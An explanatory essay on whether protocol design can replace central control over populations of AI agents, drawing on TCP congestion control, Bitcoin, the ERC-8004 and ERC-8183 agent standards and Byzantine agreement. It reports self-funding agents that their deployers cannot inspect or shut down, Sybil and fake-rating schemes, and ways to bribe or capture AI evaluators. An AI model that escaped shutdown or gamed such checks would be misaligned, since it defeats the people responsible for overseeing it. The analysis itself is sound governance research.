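# Can the architecture of a multi-agent system replace central control?

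## What is claimed when someone says architecture can replace a central controller?

A multi-agent system is a set of computer programs that act on their own and affect one another, such as trading programs on an exchange, delivery robots in a warehouse, or software assistants that negotiate a booking with each other. Any such system needs rules, and somebody or something has to enforce them. The system's operator usually does this. A company, for example, approves the programs that may join, watches what they do, and switches off the ones that misbehave. Some researchers and engineers think a large population of AI agents could do without an operator in this role if the system made rule-breaking impossible, unprofitable, or likely to bring punishment from the other agents.

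Whether architecture can replace a central controller depends a good deal on how those terms are defined. An agent is a program, now usually containing a language model, that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little supervision. The architecture of a system is the set of protocols, interfaces, permissions and payoffs that determine what its agents can do and what they gain or lose by doing it. A central controller is a single body with authority to admit members, interpret and change the rules, and stop actions. The purest case is what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "singular governance", where one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the infrastructure the agents run on and oversees the whole system.

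A system has no central controller only if no single body could set or change its rules, exclude someone or make an exception by its own decision, even if it wanted to. A car park with an automatic barrier is easily mistaken for such a system because it has no attendant, but its owner chose the tariff and can raise it, ban a number plate or leave the barrier up for a friend. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a case closer to having no controller, in which rules exist without a ruler. When thousands of agents bargain, somebody is behind each deal, but the going prices and standard terms that come out of all the deals "have no author".

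### Why anyone would want to be rid of the controller

The best-known argument is about knowledge and comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek pointed out that the dispute over economic planning was about whether one authority should plan for the whole economy or many individuals should each plan their own part, not about whether to plan at all. A central planner works from statistics, which Hayek says by their nature leave out the circumstances of time and place, so the planner has to find some way of leaving decisions that depend on those circumstances to the "man on the spot" (reproduced in Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's The Use of Knowledge in Society*).

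Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, applied this to computers. Thousands of programmers each know which of their tasks matter and what trade-offs those tasks can tolerate, but an operating system that allocates the machine's resources by one fixed rule can't use any of that knowledge. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues on engineering grounds that a single central agent managing every interaction is impractical in a large system, because it can't scale, adds delay and takes everything down when it fails.

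This argument is good against a controller who directs each agent's actions, but much weaker against one who enforces rules, since enforcing rules doesn't require knowing what each agent is about to do. Hayek himself relied on law to provide such rules. Miller and Drexler quote a later passage of his in which the purpose of law is to let a person know which facts he may count on, so that he can plan with what he knows.

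The other two complaints are that a lone controller is a single point of failure and that it can abuse its power. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) addresses both with a design principle called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or betrayal is enough to open it. Banks use this system for safe-deposit boxes. Architecture can also limit power without keys. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig observes in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* that governments found it hard to stop news getting out of Bosnia or East Timor because the internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying what it contains or who sent it.

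Separation of privilege, however, is a reason to split authority among several holders, not to remove it. An architecture can also be a single point of failure. Saltzer and Schroeder advise designers to keep shared mechanisms to a minimum, since a mechanism that everyone depends on has to satisfy everyone. A protocol used by a million agents is an extreme example of such a mechanism.

### Three ways a system can enforce a rule by itself

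The most direct way is to prevent violations, as a metro ticket gate does by staying shut until the passenger presents a valid ticket. The research literature calls this regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) models the system as a map of all the paths it could take from one state to the next, and regimentation makes the paths that contain a violation inaccessible. This takes away some of the agents' autonomy. *Governing Governance* (2017) points out that somebody has to be able to build the barrier, and that the barrier makes no exceptions, so one that prevents speeding also slows a driver on the way to an emergency. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that prevention is difficult or impossible for many kinds of action.

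A system can also leave the forbidden action open and make sure that it doesn't pay. A supermarket trolley takes a coin and gives it back when the shopper returns the trolley. Nobody stops the shopper from abandoning it in a hedge. Roughly, for someone who cares only about the money, a breach is unprofitable when

$$p \times L > g$$

where *g* is the gain from the breach, *L* is the loss that follows and *p* is the chance that the loss really does follow. The nice thing about the trolley is that *p* is 1. The coin stays in the slot whether or not anyone is looking. The weak spot is *L*, because a shopper in a hurry may not care about a coin.

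Economists study this problem in mechanism design, where the designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for a game in which self-interested players would bring it about. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, recalls one of its proven limits, a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite published in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each keep their own valuation private, no trading scheme can in general be efficient, pay for itself and leave both sides willing to take part. For home-insulation deals between landlords and tenants, Ghoroghi would cover the scheme's losses with a public subsidy. This is sensible, but someone has to pay the subsidy and decide how large it should be.

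The remaining way is punishment by peers. If a neighbour borrows tools and never returns them, people on the street soon stop lending to him. The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which Miller and Drexler use in *Comparative Ecology* (1988) as their simplest example of order without a referee. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

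The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which programs submitted by experts played about 200 rounds against each opponent. Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, won both. Over 200 rounds against Tit for Tat, a program that always defects scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 204, while a program that always cooperates scores 600. In Miller and Drexler's simulation of a mixed population, programs that defected did very well while there were enough unconditional cooperators to exploit, and died out only after those cooperators were gone.

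All of this assumes that a cheat meets the same peers again, that they recognise it, and that the punishers are peers. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a train guard who throws a passenger off for refusing to pay a fine. The guard works for the railway, so the sanction comes from the controller rather than a peer. Ghoroghi adds that a sanction works only if the offender values what the punisher can take away, which applies to controllers and peers alike.

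### Complete mediation

An access check is worth very little if requests can bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. If the system remembers the result of an earlier check to save time, it must update that result whenever someone's authority changes.

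In their own example, several programs share one computer. A hardware register holds the lowest memory address that the running program may use and the length of its stretch of memory, and an extra circuit checks every memory reference against those two numbers. A program can't touch another program's data and needs no information about the other programs. Something has to load the register, and if any program could do it there would be no protection. So one program, the supervisor, runs with special privileges and keeps the table of which memory each program gets. The example also shows how a controller can be overlooked, because nobody seems to impose the order when it is viewed from inside one of the other programs.

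Security can also fail from below. *Markets and Computation* considers an interpreter, a program that runs other programs and can enforce rules among them. Code that runs beneath those programs, at the interpreter's own level, can ignore the interpreter and do serious damage. Security, as Miller and Drexler put it, rests on inabilities, and adding a layer on top of a system doesn't take any ability away from the code beneath it.

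The condition is hard to meet with AI agents, so careful designers state it as an assumption. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026) proposes a way to govern populations of agents in regulated finance. It assumes that all material actions pass through the design's checkpoints, and says firms should narrow or reject the design wherever important actions bypass them.

### Four jobs and two claims

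Ghoroghi works through a case in which the condition does hold, and it shows what a controller is for. The case is a design on paper with illustrative numbers. On a summer afternoon, an agent for the electricity grid asks an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts between two and four o'clock, and to answer within 60 seconds. The building operator's agent offers 150 kilowatts, since a bigger cut earns more, and proposes to achieve it by running the chilled water three degrees warmer. Every command to the cooling plant must pass through a verifier, a program with a simplified thermal model of the building. The model predicts 27.5 degrees on the top floor, give or take one degree. The verifier uses the upper end of that range, 28.5 degrees, which is above the absolute ceiling of 28 set by the rules, so the command doesn't run.

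The operator's agent tries again with a two-degree rise and some advance cooling. The prediction is 26.9, with a pessimistic bound of 27.9. The verifier accepts 47 seconds after the grid's request.

No person did anything in those 47 seconds. But the verifier only detected and stopped a breach, and it can do that only for rules it can check within seconds. The building's carbon budget is left to a later audit because the forecasts are too uncertain to justify blocking anything. Central control includes three other jobs. Somebody has to decide who is a member, which here means which agents may send commands. Somebody has to interpret the rules in a dispute; if the operator thinks the refusal was wrong, Ghoroghi has human adjudicators hear the appeal and look at the verifier's calibration record. And somebody has to change the rules. Ghoroghi calls the 28-degree ceiling a political choice,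 and changing it requires notice, the consent of every class of party and a human signature.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) objects to letting agents settle the question of meaning by vote, because agreement among them doesn't make an act permissible. Peers can agree on something that a policy forbids, and one of them may be compromised, so a separate authority has to decide. This objection is right wherever a policy exists independently of what the agents think, as in a bank or a hospital. It is weaker in a system whose members agreed from the start to be bound by majority decisions.

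Once the jobs are apart, so are the two things people mean when they say that architecture can replace a controller.

- The weak claim is that architecture *reduces* the need for a central controller. It takes over some of the four jobs, for some of the rules, and leaves the controller with less to do.
- The strong claim is that architecture *removes* the need. It does all four jobs for as long as the system runs, and there is no body in reserve.

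The weak claim is hard to deny, since even a ticket gate proves it, and the interesting disagreement is about how far it extends. The strong claim needs much more evidence, and success at one job is poor evidence about the others. Suppose a system blocks ten million forbidden commands a day without human help, but a committee rewrites its rules every spring. That system supports the weak claim very well, but it doesn't support the strong claim because the committee still decides what the rules are.

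### Where the idea comes from

Miller and Drexler's 1988 papers are an early and unusually complete statement of the claim that architecture can replace a central controller. They proposed agoric systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace, where programs own processor time and memory and charge each other for their use. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management*, Drexler and Miller (1988) worked out the incentives. Programs bid for processor time in an auction and negotiate for storage, so the system needs no central scheduler. Programs also pay rent for the memory they occupy, and the system evicts those that can't pay.

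In their view, these markets differ from human ones in the kind of rule they rely on. A legal system can only penalise theft after it happens, while a computer can turn the rule against theft into a "genuine constraint". *Comparative Ecology* says that programs in such a market could no more steal than people can travel faster than light.

They come close to the strong claim on theft, but not elsewhere. They knew of no secure way to move money between machines that distrust each other without a third machine that both trust to act as a bank, and each currency needed its own mint. They also expected a good deal of central direction to remain within the market because negotiating every small transaction costs more than it is worth, which is also why firms exist.

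Lessig reached the same conclusion from law. His 1999 book *Code, and Other Laws of Cyberspace* argued that software regulates people much as statutes do. He wrote that the internet's resistance to control is a property of its code, and that the code can change. This is nearly the opposite of the lesson people draw when they quote him, as they often do, in support of replacing authorities with code. For example, a website that admits only adults could ask for a digital certificate that proves the visitor's age and nothing else, or for one that also reveals name, address and citizenship. Both keep children out, and some engineer chose between them. "People write the code," as Lessig puts it, so it still matters who gets a say in what they write. Lessig (1999), in *The Code Is the Law*, also asks whether the code regulates in the open. On this account, code can take over enforcing the rules,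 but people still make them, and those people are now the programmers.

### Hu and Rong's argument

The most developed recent version of the case comes from Hu and Rong (2026), in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, and it starts from a different worry. Their concern is that for some AI systems a controller may simply not be available. By decentralised AI they mean systems that run on infrastructure such as blockchains, with no central operator. The argument goes roughly like this:

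1. Law and policy work by addressing someone. A licence, a fine and a "privacy by design" mandate all tell a person or a company what to do. For that to work, there has to be somebody identifiable, their compliance has to be observable, some authority has to have jurisdiction over them, and their obedience has to change what the system does.
2. A decentralised AI system may have nobody to address. Anyone can copy and modify an openly published model, launch it under a pseudonym on rented hardware and let it pay its own bills in cryptocurrency. Hu and Rong call this the accountability gap.
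3. Or there may be somebody, but somebody who can't alter the running system. This is the incapacitation gap.
4. Either gap on its own is enough to defeat governance by address.
5. A constraint in the protocol needs neither an addressee nor a cooperative owner, because it acts at the moment of execution. A crash barrier works whatever the driver has in mind. If a network gives computing power only to agents that present a verifiable identifier, then an agent without one doesn't break a rule. It just doesn't run.

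So, they conclude, the governing of such systems has to move from policy into protocol.

Hu and Rong's example for the third premise is Tornado Cash, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that hides who is paying whom. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, and the program kept processing transactions. But they also cite research showing that sanctions sharply cut the volume of transactions because the intermediaries around the program complied. The law couldn't stop the program, but it did affect many of the people who used it and may have reduced money laundering.

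Hu and Rong support the second premise with Spore.fun, a project whose agents issue their own tokens, pay for their own sealed computing and have produced five generations of offspring that the original deployers can't inspect or shut down. Such systems therefore exist, but Hu and Rong place many decentralised systems well short of this extreme, and when a company runs an agent on its own account, the company is the addressee.

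The premises also don't establish the strong claim. At most, they show that a controller may be out of reach, not that the system works well without one. The failure of law doesn't guarantee that protocols will succeed either. The protocols that Hu and Rong discuss, two draft Ethereum standards for agents called ERC-8004 and ERC-8183, bind only the agents that choose to enter, and agents may leave for laxer systems.

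Hu and Rong don't make the strong claim. They concede that protocols always depend on institutions. Somebody has to set the terms for the makers of secure chips and the designers of blockchains, and even Bitcoin relies on written improvement proposals, software maintainers and a good deal of social consensus. They say this relocates the political problem, because power passes to the chip vendors, core maintainers and certification bodies that control the technical chokepoints. This small group, which hardly anyone elected, decides which actions the protocol forbids, and Hu and Rong warn that its members are often less accountable to the public than the regulators they displace.

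## Which systems already enforce their rules without a central controller?

The best evidence for the claim comes from systems older than AI agents. Since 1988, computers on the internet have shared its links by slowing down when the links are busy, without any authority setting their speeds. Bitcoin has settled payments since 2009 without a bank. Developers on Ethereum, another blockchain, are trying to build something similar for agents that hire one another, but they have achieved much less so far.

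### Congestion control on the internet

The internet carries data in packets. When packets reach a router faster than it can pass them on, the router queues the surplus, and when the queue is full it drops packets. Under TCP, the protocol that has long carried most web pages, email and downloads, the receiving computer acknowledges what arrives and the sender resends whatever is not acknowledged.

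Van Jacobson reported in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) that, starting in October 1986, traffic between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the university campus 400 yards away fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. The queues had become so long that senders gave up waiting and sent second copies of packets that were still on their way, which the rules allowed. The copies made the queues longer, which produced more copies.

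Jacobson's remedy changed only the senders, not the routers. Each sender keeps a limit on how many packets it may have sent but not yet had acknowledged. As long as every packet arrives, the sender raises the limit by one packet per round trip. When a packet goes missing, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the limit. In the first version, the limit dropped to one packet and then rose quickly to half its previous value. Engineers call this scheme additive increase and multiplicative decrease.

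The rule also divides the capacity fairly, though no sender knows how many others there are. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain explained why in their 1989 paper, *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks*. Suppose a link can carry 100 packets per round trip, and two senders fill it, one sending 80 and the other 20.

| | Sender A | Sender B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
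| Link full | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Both halve | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Link full again, 25 round trips later | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| Both halve | 32.5 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Link full again | 57.5 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Both halve | 28.75 | 21.25 | 7.5 |
| Link full again | 53.75 | 46.25 | 7.5 |

Adding one packet to each sender's limit leaves the gap between them unchanged, but halving both limits cuts the gap in half. If each sender subtracted 10 packets instead of halving, the gap would stay at 60. The example assumes that both senders notice the loss at the same moment and have equal round-trip times. On the real internet, senders with shorter round trips raise their limits faster and get more than an equal share.

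Nothing in this scheme makes a sender halve its limit. Suppose two senders have 50 packets each and one stops reacting to losses. The honest sender drops to 25, both grow until the link is full at 62.5 and 37.5, and the honest sender halves again. When the link next fills, the cheat has about 72 packets and the honest sender 28. A breach isn't worthwhile when *p* × *L* > *g*, but here *p*, the chance of suffering for it, was close to zero because hardly anyone was looking for cheats.

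The rule held anyway, largely because it was deep inside the operating system, where most users never look, and a few operating systems supplied nearly all the implementations. Berkeley Unix, from which many manufacturers took their networking code, included it from 1988. In 1989 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's standards, made it compulsory for every implementation of TCP. Like a speed limiter fitted to a lorry at the factory, the rule is a default that users could remove but almost never do, which makes it different from prevention, lost profit or punishment by peers.

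*TCP Congestion Control with a Misbehaving Receiver* (1999), by Stefan Savage and three colleagues, showed that the person downloading could also cheat, without changing the sender's software. The sender sets its speed according to the acknowledgements it gets back, so misleading ones can make a sender that follows the rules transmit as fast as the receiver likes. The attacks exploited the published standard rather than bugs in particular programs. Savage and his colleagues also designed a fix that requires the receiver to return an unpredictable number from each packet, so it can't acknowledge data it hasn't received. Cheating offered receivers faster downloads, and open-source operating systems gave them the means to do it, but there is little sign that many did.

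A controller has four jobs: admitting members, stopping breaches, interpreting the rules and changing them. Congestion control relied at least partly on a centre for all four. Network operators decided who could connect, while the Task Force and the makers of operating systems settled what the rule was. Millions of machines did divide capacity among themselves second by second without a centre, which no controller could plausibly have done. But these machines followed the rule, so their coordination is weaker evidence about machines with an incentive to break it.

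### Bitcoin

Bitcoin is a harder test because it has to work among people who would cheat if they could. Its record of payments is stored on thousands of computers, called nodes, that belong to unrelated people. To pay someone, a coin owner uses a secret key to sign a message transferring coins to them. Every node that receives the message checks for itself that the signature matches the coins, that nobody has already spent them, and that the payment doesn't give out more than it takes in. If any check fails, the node discards the message instead of passing it on. If someone who owns three coins tries to spend five, the nodes reject the payment rather than fine the sender.

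Agreeing on the order of payments is harder. Suppose someone with one coin signs it over to a bookshop and also to a friend. Each payment is valid on its own, but only the earlier one should count, and nodes in different places may receive them in a different order. The nodes can't reliably settle the order by an ordinary vote, because Bitcoin is permissionless, meaning that anyone can join without approval. One person could pose as ten thousand voters, which is called a Sybil attack. When Bitcoin appeared, computer scientists had known for decades how to hold a vote even when some participants lie, but those methods start from a fixed list of participants.

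Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, got round it by making influence depend on computing power rather than on the number of participants. The method is proof of work:

1. Computers called miners collect valid payments into a block and add the fingerprint of the previous block. A fingerprint, or hash, is a number of fixed length that changes unpredictably whenever the data changes.
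2. Each miner looks for an extra number that brings the new block's own fingerprint below a set target. There is no known way to do this except by trial and error.
3. The miner that finds one sends the block to everyone. The nodes can confirm it with a single calculation, and they also check every payment inside.
4. If two versions of the record compete, nodes follow the one with the most work behind it.

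The software adjusts the target so that a block appears about every ten minutes. Each block contains the fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who wants to change an old payment has to redo the work for that block and every block since, while the rest of the network keeps adding new ones. A miner earns new coins and fees for a block only if the other nodes accept it. If they reject it because it includes an invalid payment, the miner has wasted the electricity used to produce it. The system therefore blocks invalid payments and automatically penalizes miners who try to include them.

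Nakamoto's *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System* (2008) contains a calculation of how safe this makes a payment. If an attacker has a share *a* of the computing power, everyone else has the larger share *h*, and the attacker is *z* blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

$$\left(\frac{a}{h}\right)^z$$

An attacker with a tenth of the computing power who is six blocks behind has a (1/9)⁶ chance of catching up, or about one in 530,000. A seller who waits for six blocks before shipping the goods faces a higher risk, about one in 4,100 by Nakamoto's calculation, because the attacker may have been mining in secret during the wait. The risk also depends heavily on the attacker's share of the power. An attacker with 30 percent succeeds almost 18 percent of the time against a seller who waits for five blocks, and one with more than half always catches up eventually.

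Even that attacker couldn't take other people's coins or create extra ones, because the nodes would reject any block that did either, no matter how much work went into it. The attacker could reverse their own recent payments and keep other people's payments out of the record. So Bitcoin protects its validity rules much better than it protects the order of payments.

Bitcoin does better than congestion control on the four jobs. Nobody admits members, because the cost of mining makes it unnecessary to know who they are. The nodes stop breaches by themselves. Disputes about what a rule means hardly arise, because a payment either passes the checks or doesn't. But this also means that if a thief copies someone's secret key and moves the coins, the transfer is valid and the victim has nobody to appeal to. People still change the rules, including in emergencies, and they have more influence than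 the design suggests. Most nodes run a single program, Bitcoin Core, or one derived from it. There is a good technical reason for this, since two programs that disagreed about whether a payment was valid could split the record.

### Paying an agent for its work

Bitcoin can check whether someone has paid, but not whether they got what they paid for. Agents that hire each other need to check both, for example when one offers another 40 dollars to translate a lease from Portuguese. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way to do this with a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and executes as written.

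1. The client's agent creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. It names the provider, here a translating agent, at once or later.
2. Once they agree on the price, the client pays the 40 dollars into the contract. After this, the client can't withdraw the money by its own decision.
3. The provider does the translation and submits a reference to it, such as its fingerprint.
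4. The evaluator, and nobody else, declares the job complete or rejects it. The contract then pays the provider, minus any fees, or refunds the client.
5. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund.

The contract enforces these steps very well. The provider can't pay itself, and the client can't take the money back once the work is in. But the contract can't assess the quality of the Portuguese translation. It pays when the right address calls the right function, so it relies on the evaluator's judgment. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that "a malicious evaluator can complete or reject arbitrarily", and there is no appeal. A client acting as its own evaluator can reject good work and get its money back. An evaluator that doesn't answer also hurts the provider, because the refund goes to the client.

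For some tasks, the evaluator can be a program that checks the work. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, includes its own experiment in which the task is to compute the fingerprint of a document of between 5,601 and 41,976 bytes. One kind of evaluator is an ordinary address, which can approve a wrong answer or reject a right one. Another is a smart contract that recomputes the fingerprint and compares it with the answer. Nobody can bribe the contract, but it has to repeat the whole job, so it suits only tasks that take little computation to repeat. Mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly would make more tasks checkable by program, but not translation.

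For such work, the supporters of ERC-8183 suggest something closer to a judge. MPost's *Virtuals Protocol Unveils New ERC-8183 Standard To Enable Trustless Commerce*, a trade-press report on the launch, mentions AI systems that compare a piece of writing or a design with the original request, and committees for expensive jobs. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists ways to corrupt these judges. A provider can bribe one, secretly run one, or fill the pool of candidates with its own evaluators.

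I don't think this makes the design pointless, and "no centre" isn't quite the right test for it.

Someone still has to interpret the rules, but the two parties can pick a different evaluator for each job, as companies do when they choose an arbitrator, so no single body decides every case. This reduces central power as long as the parties can tell a good evaluator from a bad one.

However, the example code that comes with the standard does have a central controller. Whoever deploys it becomes its administrator and can replace the program, set the fees and decide which add-on programs a job may use. The code allows fees to total 100 percent and looks them up at payment, so an administrator could take the entire 40 dollars after the translator has delivered. An administrator can give up these powers, but the code doesn't require it.

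### Registries for strangers

A client that has never used the translator or the evaluator needs a reason to trust them. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three public registries for this. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what it offers. The reputation registry stores ratings from clients. Through the validation registry, an agent can request an independent check of its work, for example by validators who run the job again and stand to lose a deposit if they lie, or by sealed hardware that produces evidence of what it ran.

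Each of them records a claim that somebody else has to judge. According to a later text of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard, the identity registry can't guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. The agent's owner also chooses the validator, which can create a conflict of interest.

The identity and reputation registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registry entry on three blockchains up to 13 May and counted 173,473 registered agents. Only about 12,000 of these agents had a valid description file that declared at least one service (3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base). The researchers found no validation registry operating on any of the three blockchains.

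The ratings were worse. Early versions of the standard required an agent to sign a permission before a client could rate it. The contracts that Xiong and colleagues studied accept a rating from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators, and an owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Between 98.7 and 100 percent of the ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task. One more top rating, which cost 0.3 cents on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum, was enough to lift the typical rated agent's average above 90 out of 100. Lowering an agent's average is just as easy, because the contract puts practically no limit on the size of a score. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about minus 155,000 would have pulled that average down to zero.

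Xiong and colleagues also looked for reviewers whose wallets got their first money from the same source, and flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as likely members of coordinated groups. This evidence is circumstantial, since strangers can share a source of funds. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 86.8 percent of rated agents on Base with none. The money at risk was small. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments, and the study doesn't establish that anyone lost money by trusting a false score.

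One proposed fix, *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), limits the damage fake agents can do instead of trying to detect them. Each agent sets a limit on how much it will risk on each agent it knows, and a payment to a stranger must travel along a chain of these links. If honest agents have only two links to a fraudster's group, each with a limit of 10 dollars, they can have at most 20 dollars at risk there at any time, even if the fraudster creates 10,000 fake agents that all vouch for one another. A payment reduces the limit on each link it uses until the client reports on the result, and a bad report makes the reduction permanent. Approving a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents.

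This is a clever design, and its bound doesn't depend on recognising a fake. But the network has to start with a set of trusted, honest agents, and somebody has to choose them. The client's report is also a judgement that the protocol can't check.

As of October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still describe ERC-8004 as a proposed standard. They put the number of agent identities in blockchain-based markets at more than 550,000. That count isn't limited to ERC-8004 and, given what Xiong and colleagues found in May, is a poor guide to how many agents do any work. ERC-8183 is also a draft, and there is little published evidence of its use. Docs.rs' *erc8183 0.5.0*, the documentation for a third-party software kit, lists a working deployment on the Monad blockchain. In the *ERC-8183* discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, developers of an evaluator service say they are still on a test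 network and preparing for an outside audit. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* reports two more drafts that month, one of them for decisions by groups of agents.

### What the successes have in common

Congestion control and Bitcoin both depend on conditions that a machine can check, such as whether a packet is missing or a signature is valid. So do the parts of ERC-8183 that work well, such as the deadline and the rule about who may release the money. The quality of the translation is a problem because a machine can assess it but can't settle it by calculation.

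The successful rules are also narrow. TCP's rule limits how much unacknowledged data a sender can have in the network, regardless of what the packets contain. Bitcoin's rules concern entries in Bitcoin's own record, so a node already has all the data it needs to check them. Enforcing a rule against fraud or discrimination would require facts from outside the system, which someone would have to supply.

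The software also came from only a few makers, which complicates any argument against central power that relies on these cases. A few operating systems made congestion control universal, and one dominant program keeps Bitcoin's nodes in agreement. The makers can't give anyone orders, but the software they release largely determines the rules everyone follows.

AI agents are unlikely to meet this last condition as TCP did. An agent's behaviour depends heavily on its harness (the instructions, tools and memory that surround the language model), and Hu and Rong point out that someone can reconfigure a harness within hours. Removing TCP's speed limiter meant rewriting part of an operating system, whereas changing how an agent bargains may take only a new paragraph of instructions. A protocol for agents therefore can't assume that its members will behave as their makers intended, so it has to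 check each action when it arrives, as Bitcoin's nodes do. For the lease, that means checking the payment and the deadline and leaving someone else to read the translation.

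## Can a system count on most of its agents being honest?

If no program can judge the translated lease, perhaps a panel of agents can. Suppose the contract sends the translation to a hundred agents and pays the translator if most of them approve. A few dishonest agents shouldn't change the result, as long as the hundred agents are separate parties and don't all make the same mistake. Even then, if the agents have to reach agreement by exchanging messages, a bare majority of honest agents isn't enough.

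### Three generals and one traitor

The standard result comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree by messenger whether to attack or retreat. Some of them may be traitors, and a traitor can tell different colleagues different things. Engineers call this kind of failure a Byzantine fault. It doesn't require malice, since a broken sensor can also report different values to different computers.

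Take a commander and two lieutenants, where one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants have to do the same thing as each other, and if the commander is loyal, they have to do what he ordered. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander. Lieutenant 2 then tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two explanations:

- The commander is loyal and Lieutenant 2 is lying, so Lieutenant 1 must attack.
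- The commander is a traitor who gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way, so he can't tell which explanation is right. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander, he has to retreat for the same reason, whatever Lieutenant 1 tells him. So a traitorous commander can make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat. Further messages don't help as long as the traitor lies consistently.

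Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes the commander's order on to the other two, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants may have three conflicting orders, but they all have the same three, so they reach the same decision.

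In general, coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 participants. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing every larger case to the case of three generals. If some method let 300 generals cope with 100 traitors, then three generals could each play the parts of 100 and use it to cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A hundred agents can therefore tolerate at most 33 traitors, fewer than the 49 that would still leave an honest majority.

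Signed messages let the loyal generals agree however many traitors there are, provided nobody can forge a general's signature and anybody can check it. Three generals are then enough to cope with one traitor. Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order from the commander. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants show each other their copies, see that he is a traitor and fall back on an order they agreed in advance, such as retreat.

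However, this relies on the generals noticing when a message fails to arrive. Lamport and colleagues assume a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. On the internet a message may take arbitrarily long, so the one-third limit returns even with signatures, because nobody can tell whether an agent is a traitor staying silent or an honest agent whose message is late. With 33 possible traitors among a hundred agents, an agent can't wait for more than 67 replies, since the other 33 may never come. Any two sets of 67 have at least 34 agents in common. At most 33 of those are traitors, so at least one honest agent is in both sets and prevents them from settling on different answers. With 34 possible traitors, an agent could wait for only 66 replies, and two sets might share just 32 agents, all of whom could be traitors.

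Agents can agree on a wrong answer. Lamport and colleagues suggest a majority vote on what each general thinks, and argue that a few traitors can swing the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision is clearly bad. This is reasonable for a battle plan but less reassuring for translating a lease, because honest agents can be evenly divided over a translation that is wrong.

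### Who counts as a participant?

The one-third limit applies to a share of the participants, so it can't be used until someone has counted them. Lamport and colleagues assume that whoever receives a message knows who sent it, and suggest fixed lines between the computers to ensure this. Signatures can also identify senders, but only if the system knows which signatures belong to different participants. In a permissionless system, anyone can create another key. An attacker facing a hundred honest agents needs only 50 fake ones to control a third of the total. This is a Sybil attack, and it costs very little if registration is free.

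Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that without a logically central authority to vouch for one identity per participant, one participant can always pose as many, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions of resource parity and coordination among entities". Such an authority may be easy to overlook. Douceur gives the example of a storage system that had no operator but identified each computer partly by its internet address. It therefore relied on ICANN, the organisation that oversees how those addresses are handed out, to limit the number of identities.

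Douceur examined two of the remedies that people still propose. One is to make every newcomer do some work, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. A participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system is meant to admit can then pass as ρ participants. If the puzzle is easy enough for a phone, a server that computes a thousand times as fast can pass as a thousand agents. Everyone also has to solve their puzzles at the same time, or one machine can solve them one after another and collect unlimited identities. Bitcoin avoids this by counting work instead of identities, but that uses a great deal of electricity and favours whoever has the cheapest power and the best machines.

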